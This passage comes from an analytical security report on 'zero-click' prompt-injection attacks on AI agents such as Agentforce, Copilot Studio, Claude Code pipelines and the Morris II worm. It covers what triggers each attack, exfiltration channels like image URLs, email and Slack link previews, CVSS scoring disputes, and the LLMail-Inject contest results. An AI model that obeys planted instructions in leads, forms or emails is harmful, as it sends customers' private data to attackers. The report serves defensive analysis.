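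This closed one route for data to leave, but employees could still expose Agentforce to a stranger's lead. Capsule Security then found PipeLeak, an attack in which Agentforce sent the data by email. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that this attack also ran only after an internal user asked the agent to review or process the lead. One malicious lead could make the agent send out other leads in bulk.

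Accounts of SalesBleed, which Zenity Labs disclosed in September 2026, differ on whether a person had to act. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes data theft "without any interaction from the victim", which began when an agent processed a malicious lead "as part of normal business operations". This could mean that the agent handled every new lead automatically. But *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the instruction stayed in the database until an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) also describes an internal user processing the lead with Agentforce.

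The second version is more likely, partly because of how the data leaked. Agentforce put company names, deal sizes and email addresses into an image URL, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. This suggests somebody had Agentforce's answer open on a screen, because an agent working in the background would normally have no browser to load the image.

SalesBleed could also leak data without a browser, through the workplace chat program Slack. When someone posts a link, Slack contacts the linked site to make a preview. If Agentforce posted a link containing stolen data, Slack would send the data to the attacker whether or not anyone read the message. A company that ran Agentforce on every new lead and let it post to Slack might therefore have been vulnerable to a strictly zero-click version of the exploit. Neither Antipov nor 三村 describes a test of that configuration.

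The malicious lead also stayed in the database, and Antipov points out that the instruction could take effect on any new request about it. An employee who noticed something wrong might have mistakenly thought the data was safe, because Agentforce could report, after the data had already left, that it had blocked some content.

SalesBleed could also make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack threads, with no confirmation and no clear sign of who had prompted them. That attack needs an additional human act, since a colleague would presumably have to follow a link or reply. Zenity Labs confirmed on 21 September that Salesforce had fixed the whole chain. Agentforce now requires the user's confirmation by default before it takes risky actions in Slack.

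### What started the ShareLeak agent?

ShareLeak is a better candidate for a strict zero-click exploit. Capsule Security found this flaw in Copilot Studio and reported it in November 2025, and Microsoft fixed it the following January. The attacker wrote instructions in the comment field of a SharePoint form. Copilot Studio joined this text directly to the agent's instructions, so the model processed it as a developer instruction. The agent then looked up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers in connected SharePoint lists and emailed them to the attacker.

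No one had to act for the attack to finish, since the agent could send email by itself. Adversa AI adds that the company's data-loss protection, which looks for sensitive information leaving the organisation, did not trigger because the agent used a legitimate Outlook action. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious in some runs, but the data still left the organisation.

It is less certain that the submission started the agent. CSO Online describes the malicious text as moving "from form submission to agent execution without any resistance", but also says that the agent "later ingests" it. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) says an attacker could use the form input to trigger connected Copilot actions. Claw Times, which summarises other outlets' reporting, advises companies to check any Copilot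 Studio agents with "SharePoint form triggers". These accounts fit an agent that starts when a form arrives, but they do not rule out an employee asking the agent to go through the latest submissions.

Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists User Interaction as None, but that doesn't establish that ShareLeak needed no request, because GitHub gave DuneSlide the same value and DuneSlide needed a prompt from a developer. The best reason to think ShareLeak needed no request is a CSO Online article that covers both ShareLeak and PipeLeak, which come from the same research team. It describes an employee making a request in PipeLeak but mentions no request in ShareLeak.

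| Attack | What starts the agent | How the data leaves | Is submitting the form enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ForcedLeak | An employee asks about the lead | An image request | No |
| PipeLeak | An employee asks about the lead | The agent sends an email | No |
| SalesBleed | An employee asks about the lead | A browser loads an image, or Slack previews a link | No |
| ShareLeak | Probably the submission itself | The agent sends an email | Probably |

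Somebody also had to connect the ShareLeak agent to the form, the customer lists and Outlook. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* lists SharePoint forms and email inboxes among the sources that agents take in "on the default configuration". A new agent can't already be connected to a company's forms, so this presumably means that Copilot Studio allows these sources without further security settings. The connections count as setup, as in AgentFlayer.

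### Agents in software pipelines

Software teams use automated pipelines to check and build code. When a contributor proposes a change (a pull request), a service such as GitHub Actions can start a temporary machine (a runner) to test it. Some teams now also have the runner start a coding agent, for example to review the change. On a public project the contributor may be a stranger, so an attacker can start the agent by opening a pull request.

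TrustFall becomes zero-click when Claude Code runs through the official GitHub action. Adversa AI found that Claude Code never shows the folder-trust dialog in that setting, so the malicious project's server starts for every pull request branch that the pipeline processes. On a developer's own computer, the server starts only after the developer accepts the dialog.

A dialog would not work on a pipeline runner, because no one is there to answer it and the job would hang until it timed out. A tool that runs this way, called headless, therefore needs an answer set in advance. Claude Code in effect approved any server defined by the project. It could instead have ignored such servers unless whoever set up the pipeline had listed them, which would have kept most of the convenience.

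The server could read whatever the runner held, including the keys a company uses to deploy its software and the certificates it uses to sign that software as genuine. Someone who stole a signing certificate could pass off malicious software as the company's own, so in this respect the headless attack could do more harm than the one on a developer's computer.

Anthropic's argument that the developer consents by accepting the folder applies poorly to a pipeline, where nobody accepts anything. Adversa AI notes that Anthropic's reply did not address this case. Anthropic could still argue that the person who set up the pipeline agreed to run an agent on pull requests, but that person agreed before the attacker's pull request existed and may have wanted the agent only to read the code.

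How much risk TrustFall adds also depends on the pipeline. Running the tests in a pull request already means running a stranger's code, so teams that do this for outside contributors should already keep secrets off those runners. The added risk is greater if a team treats the agent as a reviewer and gives it a runner with valuable keys. A GitHub project can also require a maintainer to approve runs for outsiders' pull requests. If it does, the attack is no longer strict zero-click.

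As in the version with the dialog, the model doesn't have to obey any planted text. By contrast, indirect prompt injection in a pipeline works only if the agent reads the attacker's text, in a pull request or a public problem report (an "issue"), and follows it. In the GitHub attack that Chang and colleagues discuss, a user asked the agent to deal with the attacker's issue. If a project ran the same agent automatically on every new issue, the attacker wouldn't need that request but would still need the model to comply.

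### How realistic was Morris II?

In February 2024, researchers demonstrated a chain of attacks that needed no user requests. Their worm, Morris II, was a piece of text that copied itself from one AI email assistant to another. According to Adversa AI's summary, the text made the model repeat it in its output and also send spam or leak personal data. The assistant's email then carried the text into the next assistant's RAG store. The team tested assistants built on Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and LLaVA, with instructions hidden in both text and images.

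These assistants processed incoming mail automatically. In EchoLeak, an employee's question had to start the search that retrieved the planted text. If an assistant instead searches its store whenever mail arrives, the next relevant email can cause it to retrieve that text. An innocent colleague might send that email, but the attacker could also send it, so the worm doesn't strictly need anyone else to act.

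The set-up differed from most people's mail assistants, which wait for a request. Even ZombieAgent, which brought the self-spreading email to a real product almost two years later, depended on such requests.

The assistants in the Morris II study were much closer to the customer-service agent that Microsoft and McKinsey showed in October 2024, eight months after the worm. That agent also read every email and sent messages by itself, but it normally wrote to a human consultant, and a worm stops when it reaches a person whose mail no assistant processes. To spread widely, Morris II would need many organisations to run automatic assistants that write to one another and obey the same text. The study showed that the mechanism worked between test assistants, but not that it would spread through the mail systems of the time.

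### A scheduled run can still need a person

An attack on Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft 365 agent that carries out tasks for the user, ran unattended but was not a strict zero-click exploit. In the attack, disclosed in May 2026, the user uploaded a skill file, which tells the agent how to do a type of task, without knowing that an attacker had added instructions to it. When the agent later used the file, it sent a message containing links that would let anyone download the user's documents. daily.dev reports that the attack worked in all five trials and needed no human approval, and warns that scheduled tasks increase the risk because they run without the user watching.

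If the agent ran on a schedule, the user would not need to make a request at that time, but would still have to upload the file beforehand. The user also acts at the end, by opening an email. Willison (2026) explains in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the agent could send this email to the user's own inbox without approval, and that the data could leave when the opened email loaded images from an outside site.

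Hardly anyone would think to avoid opening a message from their own assistant, but if the user is on holiday, the message may sit unopened for two weeks. AgentFlayer's agent wrote directly to the attacker, so it would have leaked the data even if nobody at the company was working that day.

### How common are unattended runs?

Software companies are building more agents that work without constant requests. Rijo (2026) reports in *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* that Salesforce released a system in September 2026 that lets agents pursue a goal for weeks. It came with seven ready-made agents for sales, customer service, online shops and office work, six of them generally available. An agent that works on a goal for weeks presumably takes many steps between one human instruction and the next. But we can't tell from a product launch how many customers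 use the product, or how many let it read text from strangers.

The available counts don't isolate exploits that run with no human act. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports Zenity's warning that more than 3,500 public-facing agents were open to injections like the one in AgentFlayer. "Public-facing" means that outsiders can reach an agent, so the count could include website chatbots that act only after somebody types a message, though that person can be the attacker.

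Adversa AI scored 100 agents in production use and found that 98% combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to act on the outside world. This figure is useful for judging what could go wrong once an agent is running, but it does not measure how agents start. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which waited for a question, and the Copilot Studio agent, which started by itself, both had all three properties. None of these figures is a good estimate of the share of agents that ran on events or schedules in 2026.

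### What still protects an unattended agent?

If a company changes an agent so that it reads each lead on arrival, the attacker no longer has to wait for an employee to ask about one. The same text could then go from workflow zero-click to strict zero-click without any new flaw in the software. The company also loses the chance that an employee would notice an odd answer and report it.

The attacker can also make more attempts when an agent processes mail on arrival. An agent like the one in AgentFlayer would process all 100 of an attacker's emails, whereas an assistant that reads mail only on request might never process most of them. If a model follows the instructions in a certain kind of planted email only 1% of the time, and the attempts are independent, 100 emails give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. The attempts may not be independent, since a model that doesn't follow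 one email's instructions will probably not follow those in a near copy. A company could also notice the number of emails, or limit how many messages from one sender the agent will handle.

The other barriers work the same way whether an employee or an incoming email started the agent. A model can detect that the planted text is an attack and not follow it. Permissions and limits on where data can go matter even more, because they can still prevent the harm when the model does follow the planted text.

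The Copilot Studio agent could do more than its job required. It had to look up the customer who wrote in, but its Salesforce tool let it fetch dozens of other customers' records. Its email tool accepted outside addresses, although the agent only had to forward requests to representatives inside the company. If the tool had been limited to company addresses, the agent could have done its normal job without replying to the attacker. Other agents are harder to restrict this way because their job is to answer strangers. Limiting the records those agents can read would help more.

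Companies can also require a person to approve certain actions, which adds a human act at the completion stage of an otherwise unattended run. Salesforce first called PipeLeak "configuration-specific" and pointed to optional human approval, but Claw Times reports that it later made confirmation the default for agents' email actions. Capsule objected that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. That complaint is fair if the agent sends hundreds of routine emails a day, but weaker if it asks only before writing to an address new to the company, which should happen much less often.

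## How often does the zero-click label hold up?

Adversa AI's August 2026 list of ten zero-click attacks on AI agents is useful for testing the label because Adversa AI defines zero-click as requiring nothing from the victim outside their normal workflow. For each attack, this report's own count below records what starts it, what the victim has to do, and whether it meets the strict definition (no act by anyone but the attacker) or only the workflow one. Where Adversa AI's summary differs from the discoverer's report, the count follows the discoverer's report.

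Three of the ten attacks have a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A CVE normally comes with a CVSS score, and the last column gives the User Interaction value from that score.

| Attack | What starts the run | What the victim must do | Strict or workflow? | User Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | A question to Copilot | Ask something that retrieves the attacker's email | Workflow | None |
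| DuneSlide | A prompt to Cursor | Ask for something that brings in the attacker's text | Workflow | None, for both flaws |
| TrustFall, on a developer's computer | The developer opens a project | Accept the folder-trust dialog | Neither | No CVE |
| TrustFall, in a pipeline | A pull request | Nothing | Strict | No CVE |
| PleaseFix | A request to the browser's agent | Ask it to summarise the inbox or accept an invitation | Workflow | No CVE |
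| ZombieAgent | A request to ChatGPT | Ask for something that involves Gmail | Workflow | No CVE |
| ShadowLeak | A Deep Research request | Ask for research on the day's mail | Workflow | No CVE |
| GeminiJack | An employee's search | Search for the planted document's subject | Workflow | No CVE |
| ShareLeak | Probably the form submission | Probably nothing | Probably strict | None |
| Remote Copilot Execution (the 2024 demonstrations) | A question to Copilot | Ask a question that the attacker has guessed | Workflow | No CVE |
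| Morris II | An incoming email | Nothing | Strict | No CVE |

Seven of the ten attacks do nothing until a user asks for something. Morris II is strict zero-click, but it ran only on researchers' test assistants. ShareLeak is probably strict, though the published accounts leave some doubt about whether submitting the form started the agent. TrustFall is strict in a pipeline that runs Claude Code on strangers' pull requests without a maintainer's approval. On a developer's computer, the developer must accept a dialog, and Adversa AI calls this the "one-click version".

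Between one and three of the ten exploits are strictly zero-click, depending on how we treat the doubtful cases. Three seems the fairest count because TrustFall's pipeline version runs with nobody present. A count limited to prompt injection would exclude TrustFall, which works without a model having to follow any instructions, and would leave at most two strict cases out of nine. All ten meet Adversa AI's own definition if we use the pipeline version of TrustFall.

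### Checking the summaries against the original reports

The strict total would have looked higher if it had been based only on Adversa AI's summaries, because two of them leave out the user's prompt. The ShadowLeak summary claims that one email leaks the inbox "with no user action", but Radware describes a step in which the attacker waits for the user's prompt. The summary of the 2024 demonstrations mentions only that Copilot "pulls email by default", but Bargury assumes in his slides that the user enters a prompt the attacker can guess. The summaries of EchoLeak, PleaseFix, ZombieAgent and GeminiJack do mention a user's request or task, and the DuneSlide summary describes the agent as reading the attacker's text "on the user's behalf".

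The EchoLeak entry has a smaller problem. Adversa AI says the user asks Copilot "something unrelated", but the question has to relate to some part of the attacker's email, or the search wouldn't retrieve the email. The question can still be unrelated to anything the attacker wants to steal.

Adversa AI also makes two general claims about the list that don't fit every entry. It introduces the attacks as ones where the victim "clicked nothing, approved nothing", which is wrong for TrustFall on a developer's computer. Later it writes that nobody chose to hand the agent the attacker's content in any of the ten attacks. But in TrustFall the developer opens the attacker's project, and in the first PleaseFix attack the user asks the browser to accept the attacker's invitation. Adversa AI seems to have noticed the problem with PleaseFix, because it says the later attacks, which needed only a request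 to summarise the inbox, made the class "properly zero-click".

Several entries contain more than one attack, so the totals depend on which one we count. One type of ZombieAgent attack required the user to share the attacker's file, and Radware called it one-click. In one of the PleaseFix groups, the user may have to click. Some of the 2024 demonstrations ended with Copilot giving a false bank account number, which does no damage until somebody sends money to it. Paying suppliers is part of that person's normal work, so even this might count as workflow zero-click, which suggests that the definition is too broad. Microsoft's red team would presumably exclude it, because its test allows no human interaction after the user starts the agent.

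### Why ten attacks can't give a rate

Adversa AI ranked the attacks by severity and then by how much each one "moved the agentic AI security field". The list was never meant to be representative, so one can't conclude from it that 10% to 30% of all "zero-click" disclosures are strict. Adversa AI also sells a security product for agents and discovered one of the ten attacks (TrustFall, which it ranks third).

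Even a random sample of ten attacks would be too small to estimate the share of strict ones precisely. If three of the ten were strict, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 65%.

It is unclear whether the selection makes the strict share look too low or too high. Famous attacks tend to target famous products, such as Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini, which mostly wait for a request. Agents that start by themselves are often built by companies for their own use, and flaws in them are less likely to make a list of the most important attacks. This would lower the strict share on the list, which omits, for example, the AgentFlayer attack on Copilot Studio, the clearest strict case on record. But Adversa AI considered only attacks that it regards as zero-click, so the strict share is probably lower among all published prompt injection exploits, including those that openly require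 a click.

Adding four more attacks labeled zero-click doesn't change the result much. Zenity Labs applied the label to three AgentFlayer attacks: one on Copilot Studio, one that starts when a user uploads a document to ChatGPT, and one that starts when a developer asks Cursor to handle a ticket. SOCRadar applied it to ShadowPrompt, which starts when the victim visits a web page. Only the Copilot Studio attack is strictly zero-click, which brings the total to between two and four of 14. Like Adversa AI's set, this larger set is not a random sample.

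To calculate how often the zero-click label holds up, we would need a full list of disclosures that records what started each attack. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and studies, but their first stage combines delivery and exposure, so we can't use it to separate attacks that need a user request from those that don't.

Each CVE score has a User Interaction value, but it can be used to check only some zero-click labels. Seven of Adversa AI's ten attacks have no CVE, either because the vendor fixed the flaw without an advisory or because it declined the report. A single CVE can also cover attacks that need different amounts of interaction. In *Cursor Allowlist Bypass (CVE-2026-22708)*, danusminimus divides the attacks made possible by one flaw into one-click attacks, where the user approves a command that looks safe, and zero-click attacks. The bigger problem is that the people who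 assign the values disagree on whether a routine request by the user counts as interaction.

### What one field is worth in EchoLeak's score

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces two official assessments of EchoLeak under CVSS version 3.1. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5. Both set User Interaction to None, but on a plain reading of version 3.1 the value should be Required, because the employee has to ask Copilot a question.

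We can work out how much this matters, because version 3.1 uses a fixed formula, which NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out. The score combines exploitability (how easy the attack is) with impact (how much damage it does). Each field value stands for a number. Sophos, in a worked example for another flaw, gives 0.85 for an attack over the network, 0.77 for low complexity and 0.85 for an attacker who needs no privileges. EchoLeak has all three of these values. User Interaction is 0.85 for None and 0.62 for Required, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*, a proposed extension of CVSS for AI. Exploitability is 8.22 times the product of the four numbers:

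- With None: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- With Required: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835

The impact part of the score doesn't depend on what the user does. Microsoft rated the loss of confidentiality as High (0.56), integrity as Low (0.22) and availability as None (0). The formula first combines these into 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.6568. Microsoft also set Scope to Changed, which means that a flaw in one component lets the attacker reach resources outside that component's security boundary. For that setting, impact is 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)<sup>15</sup> = 4.717.

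When Scope is Changed, the final score is 1.08 times the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

- With None: 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3
- With Required: 1.08 × (4.717 + 2.835) = 8.16, which rounds up to 8.2

Under CVSS, scores of 9.0 and above are critical and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high. Changing only the User Interaction field would therefore have moved EchoLeak from critical to high.

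NVD's score is 1.8 points lower than Microsoft's for a different reason, which is that NVD set Scope to Unchanged and the loss of integrity to None. Changing User Interaction to Required would lower Microsoft's score by 1.1 points and NVD's by 1.0, taking NVD's from 7.5 (high) to 6.5 (medium). The two official assessors' disagreement about what EchoLeak damages therefore affected the score more than counting the user's question as interaction would have.

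The formula also treats all required user actions the same. A rating of Required multiplies exploitability by 0.62 instead of 0.85, a cut of about 27%, whether the user has to ask for a summary of the morning's mail or for directions to an administration page that hardly anyone opens. A score of 8.2 would fit the definition better than 9.3, but it would still be a poor measure of how long the attacker has to wait.

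CERT/CC explains that the User Interaction field determines whether an attacker can exploit a flaw "solely at the will of the attacker", and EchoLeak's attacker could not. Microsoft's choice of None does have some support. The base score, which vendors publish, is meant to cover qualities of a flaw that FIRST describes as "constant over time and across user environments", and being asked questions is arguably an assistant's normal state. But people also click links in every company, and a required click still counts as user interaction.

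A company that disagrees with the published User Interaction value can replace it with its own, using one of CVSS's environmental fields. For example, a company whose agents read each email on arrival could choose None, and one whose staff rarely use the assistant could choose Required.

### Similar acts, different values

The scores of other exploits show how assessors treat requests and clicks in practice, and ShareLeak and SearchLeak are the simplest pair to compare. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) contains Microsoft's assessment of ShareLeak, and Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) contains its assessment of SearchLeak. Of the values that determine the base score, only User Interaction differs. It is None for ShareLeak, which scores 7.5, and Required for SearchLeak, which scores 6.5. This makes sense because ShareLeak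 probably needed nothing from anyone, while SearchLeak needed a click.

NVD then gave SearchLeak 7.5. A change history on cvefeed.io, *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), shows that NVD's analysts used Microsoft's values except for User Interaction, which they set to None, so that field accounts for the whole difference in score. None is clearly wrong for an attack that begins when the victim clicks a link. NVD added its assessment on 8 June, a week before The Hacker News reported the details of the attack. Microsoft's public description was then one sentence about command injection that didn't mention a link or a user, so the analysts may not have known about the click. But Microsoft had already published a value of Required, and it is unclear why NVD didn't follow it.

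Something similar seems to have happened with another Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that has the same one-sentence description. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) lists Microsoft's score of 6.5 with user interaction marked Required, while Secualive's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) lists a score of 7.5 with it marked None. A search of official records for zero-click flaws that relied on None would count both flaws.

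DuneSlide's two flaws, which GitHub scored as None despite the developer's "benign prompt", have identical values in MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) and *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026). (Adversa AI lists "CVSSv4.0 9.3, 9.8" for DuneSlide, which makes it look as if one flaw was worse than the other. Intruder's *CVE-2026-50549* shows that the two numbers come from two versions of the standard.)

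An earlier flaw in Cursor let injected instructions change the settings of Git, the program developers use to track changes to code, so that Git would run the attacker's commands the next time something triggered them. Intruder reproduces the official description, which also claims that "No user interaction was required as Git executes these commands automatically". But Git executes them when a person or an agent uses Git. If a developer does, that fits the "user-initiated process" that CVSS counts as interaction.

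Microsoft doesn't always rate user interaction as None when an attack starts with an ordinary message to Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes an attack in which the user opens a Word document the attacker shared and types "hi there" to Copilot. Copilot then searches the user's mail and puts an email's contents in the web address of a font, which leaks the email when the font loads. In the first version, the user had to switch to a preview before anything loaded. The researcher wanted "no user interaction besides the user just normally using Copilot", and achieved this by making Copilot open the preview itself.

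This attack is zero-click by Adversa AI's definition, and the researcher calls it that. But STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) lists User Interaction as Required, with a score of 5.3. The score is low partly because Microsoft also rated the attack's complexity as High. With Low complexity, it would have been 6.5, the same as SearchLeak's.

Another flaw required the user to ask for a summary and then click a link. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* describes an email that makes Copilot add a fake security alert to its summary. The alert appears in a panel that people tend to trust more than an email, and clicking its link can send data from the user's Teams chats to the attacker. STAR Labs (2026) lists user interaction as Required for this flaw and gives it a score of 7.1.

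| Exploit | What the victim does | Vendor's or GitHub's assessment | NVD's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShareLeak | Probably nothing | None, 7.5 | Not compared |
| EchoLeak | Asks Copilot a question | None, 9.3 | None, 7.5 |
| DuneSlide | Gives Cursor a benign prompt | None, 9.3 (version 4.0) | None, 9.8 |
| Copirate | Opens a shared document and greets Copilot | Required, 5.3 | Not compared |
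| SearchLeak | Clicks a link | Required, 6.5 | None, 7.5 |
| Permiso's fake alert | Asks for a summary and clicks a link | Required, 7.1 | Not compared |

All of Microsoft's values in the table fit the rule that interaction is Required if the victim has to deal with something the attacker sent. This rule would explain why EchoLeak and Copirate have different values even though both need the user to say something ordinary to Copilot. EchoLeak's victim could leave the email unopened, but Copirate's had to open the attacker's document. SearchLeak's victim had to click the attacker's link, and Permiso's had to ask about the attacker's email. GitHub's value for DuneSlide also fits the rule, because the developer doesn't choose the attacker's page.

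Microsoft hasn't said that it uses such a rule, and five cases are too few to be confident that it does. If it does, its User Interaction values are closer to the workflow meaning of zero-click than to the strict one. The rule has some basis in CVSS version 4.0, which refers to the user's interaction with "the attacker's payload". It has much less basis in version 3.1, which Microsoft used for all of these scores. In that version, the value is Required if a user must take any action before the attack.

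### Does required interaction change a severity rating or a bounty?

Microsoft rates each flaw's severity separately from its CVSS score. Microsoft's classification for AI systems lowers the rating for data theft by prompt injection from Critical to Important if the attack needs a click. Its classification for Windows allows the same reduction when a flaw needs user interaction.

Microsoft doesn't apply the AI classification mechanically. It rated SearchLeak Critical, although the attack needs a click and its CVSS score is only medium. It also rated Copirate Critical, although its score is even lower. Permiso's fake alert scored higher than both, but Microsoft rated it only Important.

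One possible explanation is that Microsoft describes the classification as guidelines and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. Permiso's attack can fail even after the user asks for the summary, because they may still not believe the alert. Another possible explanation is that Microsoft may have used its classification for online services, where severity depends heavily on how confidential the exposed data is. But even in that classification, Microsoft's example of a Critical flaw is a website attack that steals login tokens with "no victim interaction or actions required".

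A flaw that needs user interaction can also be critical on both the CVSS and Microsoft severity scales. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-41106* (2026) lists a Copilot flaw involving a redirect to an untrusted site, with User Interaction set to Required, a Microsoft severity of Critical and a CVSS score of 9.3, the same as EchoLeak's. The required interaction lowered the exploitability component of the score, but Microsoft offset this by rating the loss of integrity as High, compared with Low for EchoLeak.

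These ratings matter to researchers because Microsoft pays for reports of flaws. ITPro's *Microsoft is increasing payouts for its Copilot bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft added the online services classification to its Copilot bounty programme, having already added the AI classification. The bounty gives researchers a reason to remove clicks from their attacks, which is useful because real attackers would do so too. It also gives them a reason to describe an attack that still needs a user's request as needing no interaction. The rules don't settle whether that description would be right, because the AI classification's only examples of interaction are clicks. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) said it was not changing its severity criteria for now.

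Severity ratings matter less to customers when the vendor fixes the flaw on its own servers, as Microsoft does with Copilot. Microsoft said in its SearchLeak advisory that it had already fixed the flaw and users had nothing to do. It published the CVE only for transparency. Companies had nothing to install for EchoLeak either, so rating it high instead of critical wouldn't have delayed any updates. But Cursor runs on developers' computers, so companies had to update to version 3.0 to fix DuneSlide. A company that fixes critical flaws first could have waited longer to update if DuneSlide had been scored 8.8.

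NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk". A company that wants to know its risk from EchoLeak-like attacks has to consider how its staff use the assistant, which the score was not designed to measure.

### The case for the loose label

People who call EchoLeak zero-click are right that telling employees to be careful would not have stopped it. Adversa AI's advice to companies explicitly leaves out "more security awareness training for your staff" and recommends narrower permissions for agents, better logging and fewer ways for data to get out. This is good advice for most of the attacks on its list. A company that read "user interaction required" might instead think of suspicious links and give all its staff phishing training.

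The loose label also reflects real improvements in an attack. Copirate became much more dangerous when its discoverer removed the need to switch to the preview, because a user might never have pressed the extra button. Aim's researchers similarly improved EchoLeak by removing the clicks. Neither change made the attack zero-click under the strict definition, because both attacks still needed the user to talk to Copilot.

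If "zero-click" and "one-click" were the only labels, the strict definition would group EchoLeak with SearchLeak. This seems misleading, because SearchLeak's victim received a link from the attacker and could have ignored it, whereas EchoLeak's victim asked about the leave policy.

The loose label is too broad to help much in comparing attacks. It covers all ten attacks on Adversa AI's list, from a worm that runs on every incoming email to a browser agent attack that requires someone to tell the agent to accept a stranger's invitation. What counts as normal work also varies between people. Opening a document from an unknown sender is routine for a recruiter but unusual for a software developer, so Copirate could be zero-click against the recruiter and not the developer.

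### The case for the strict label

The strict definition separates attacks that the attacker can launch at will from those that have to wait for a user to act. Suppose a company will submit a sealed bid on Friday, and a competitor wants to see it first. If an agent with access to the bid reads each email on arrival, the competitor can send an email on Thursday night and have an answer within seconds. An attack like EchoLeak would work only if an employee asked Copilot something before Friday that retrieved both the competitor's email and the bid, and the competitor can't make that happen.

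The difference also affects attacks on many companies at once. An attacker who emails 1,000 companies with vulnerable event-triggered agents gets 1,000 attempts on the same day. If the companies instead have assistants that wait for a request, the attempts are spread over time, and some never happen. If an early victim notices the attack and reports it, the vendor may have time to protect the rest.

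The strict label can make a dangerous attack sound avoidable. In a company where thousands of people use an assistant every day, an attack that only needs somebody to search for the budget may soon be triggered. A security team would then be wrong to assume that the need for a request offers much protection.

The loose label tends to turn into the strict claim as others repeat it, though either definition would be fine if people used it consistently. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Aim's statement that EchoLeak doesn't rely on "any specific victim behavior", but says zero-click means "users don't need to take any action". A year later, The Next Web contrasted SearchLeak with EchoLeak, which it said "required no user interaction at all". The academic case study *EchoLeak* lists follow-up analyses that "confirm zero-click status", but it cites Aim for this, the company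 that introduced the label.

A few extra words would prevent most of the confusion. The DuneSlide records describe an attack with "no user interaction beyond a benign prompt", which makes clear that the developer did nothing careless and that the attacker had to wait for the developer to enter a prompt. Adding what the prompt has to be about would be even better, since an attack that works with any prompt is much more dangerous than one that needs a question about a particular library.

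## How likely is the agent to read the injected text?

Neither the zero-click label nor the CVSS score shows how long an attacker will have to wait for a suitable request. To find out, we have to try to estimate the probability that the agent will read the injected text.

When an assistant searches a store of mail or documents, the chance that it reads the injected text depends on how likely the user is to ask the kind of question the attacker had in mind, and how likely the search is to return the attacker's text in response. Several recent experiments measure the second probability, but estimates of the first are mostly guesswork.

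### How planted text competes with genuine text

A RAG search passes on only the passages most similar to the question, often the top five or ten. The planted text is therefore retrieved if it ranks above all but a few of the genuine passages, whatever its similarity score.

Suppose an employee asks about parental leave, the assistant reads the five highest-scoring passages, and the five best genuine ones score 0.84, 0.81, 0.79, 0.76 and 0.74. An attacker's email that scores 0.75 takes fifth place. If the company then publishes a new page about leave that scores 0.78, the email drops to sixth and the assistant no longer reads it, even though nobody has detected or deleted it. At a company with no leave policy on file, the fifth-best passage might score only 0.5, so a much cruder email would make the top five.

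### What happened when attackers knew the question

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft contest in which 839 people wrote emails designed to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. They produced 208,095 distinct attacks.

The contest had four scenarios. In the first two, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, and the organisers made sure the attacker's email was among them. In the other two, the user asked about a named subject ("Project Zenith" or the second-quarter budget), and the assistant searched the mailbox and read the ten most relevant emails. These last two were the only scenarios in which an entry could fail because the assistant never read the attacker's email.

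The contest's first phase, which used all four scenarios, received about 371,000 entries, including repeats. The number that survived each step was:

| Step | Entries left |
| --- | --- |
| Submitted | 371,000 |
| The attacker's email reached the model | 362,000 |
| The defences did not detect it | 180,000 |
| The assistant tried to send an email | 7,200 |
| The email had the right address | 6,100 |
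| The email also had the right content | 3,000 |

About 9,000 entries, or 2.4%, failed because the search didn't return them. All of these came from the two search scenarios, so the failure rate there must have been higher, about 5% if half of the entries were for those scenarios. This is still small compared with the losses at later steps. The defences detected about half of the emails that reached the model, and the assistant didn't try to send anything in response to 96% of the rest.

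The contest's design made the search easy to get past. Participants knew what the user would ask about. After each entry, the website showed them whether the search had returned their email, and they could try again without penalty. Some teams wrote subject lines to make their emails look more relevant. There was also little competition for the ten places, since the mailbox held what Abdelnabi and colleagues call "several synthetic emails". EchoLeak's attacker would have had to guess the question, compete with a real employee's mail and do without feedback from failed attempts.

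The number of attempts also suggests that the search wasn't the main obstacle. Teams that beat a text classifier had made an average of 49 earlier submissions in the scenario with ten recent emails, and 46 in the first search scenario. Against a stricter defence, in which another model judged each email, the averages were 225 and 518. The search may have contributed to this larger gap, but the numbers varied greatly between teams and exclude teams that never succeeded.

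### Planting one text among millions

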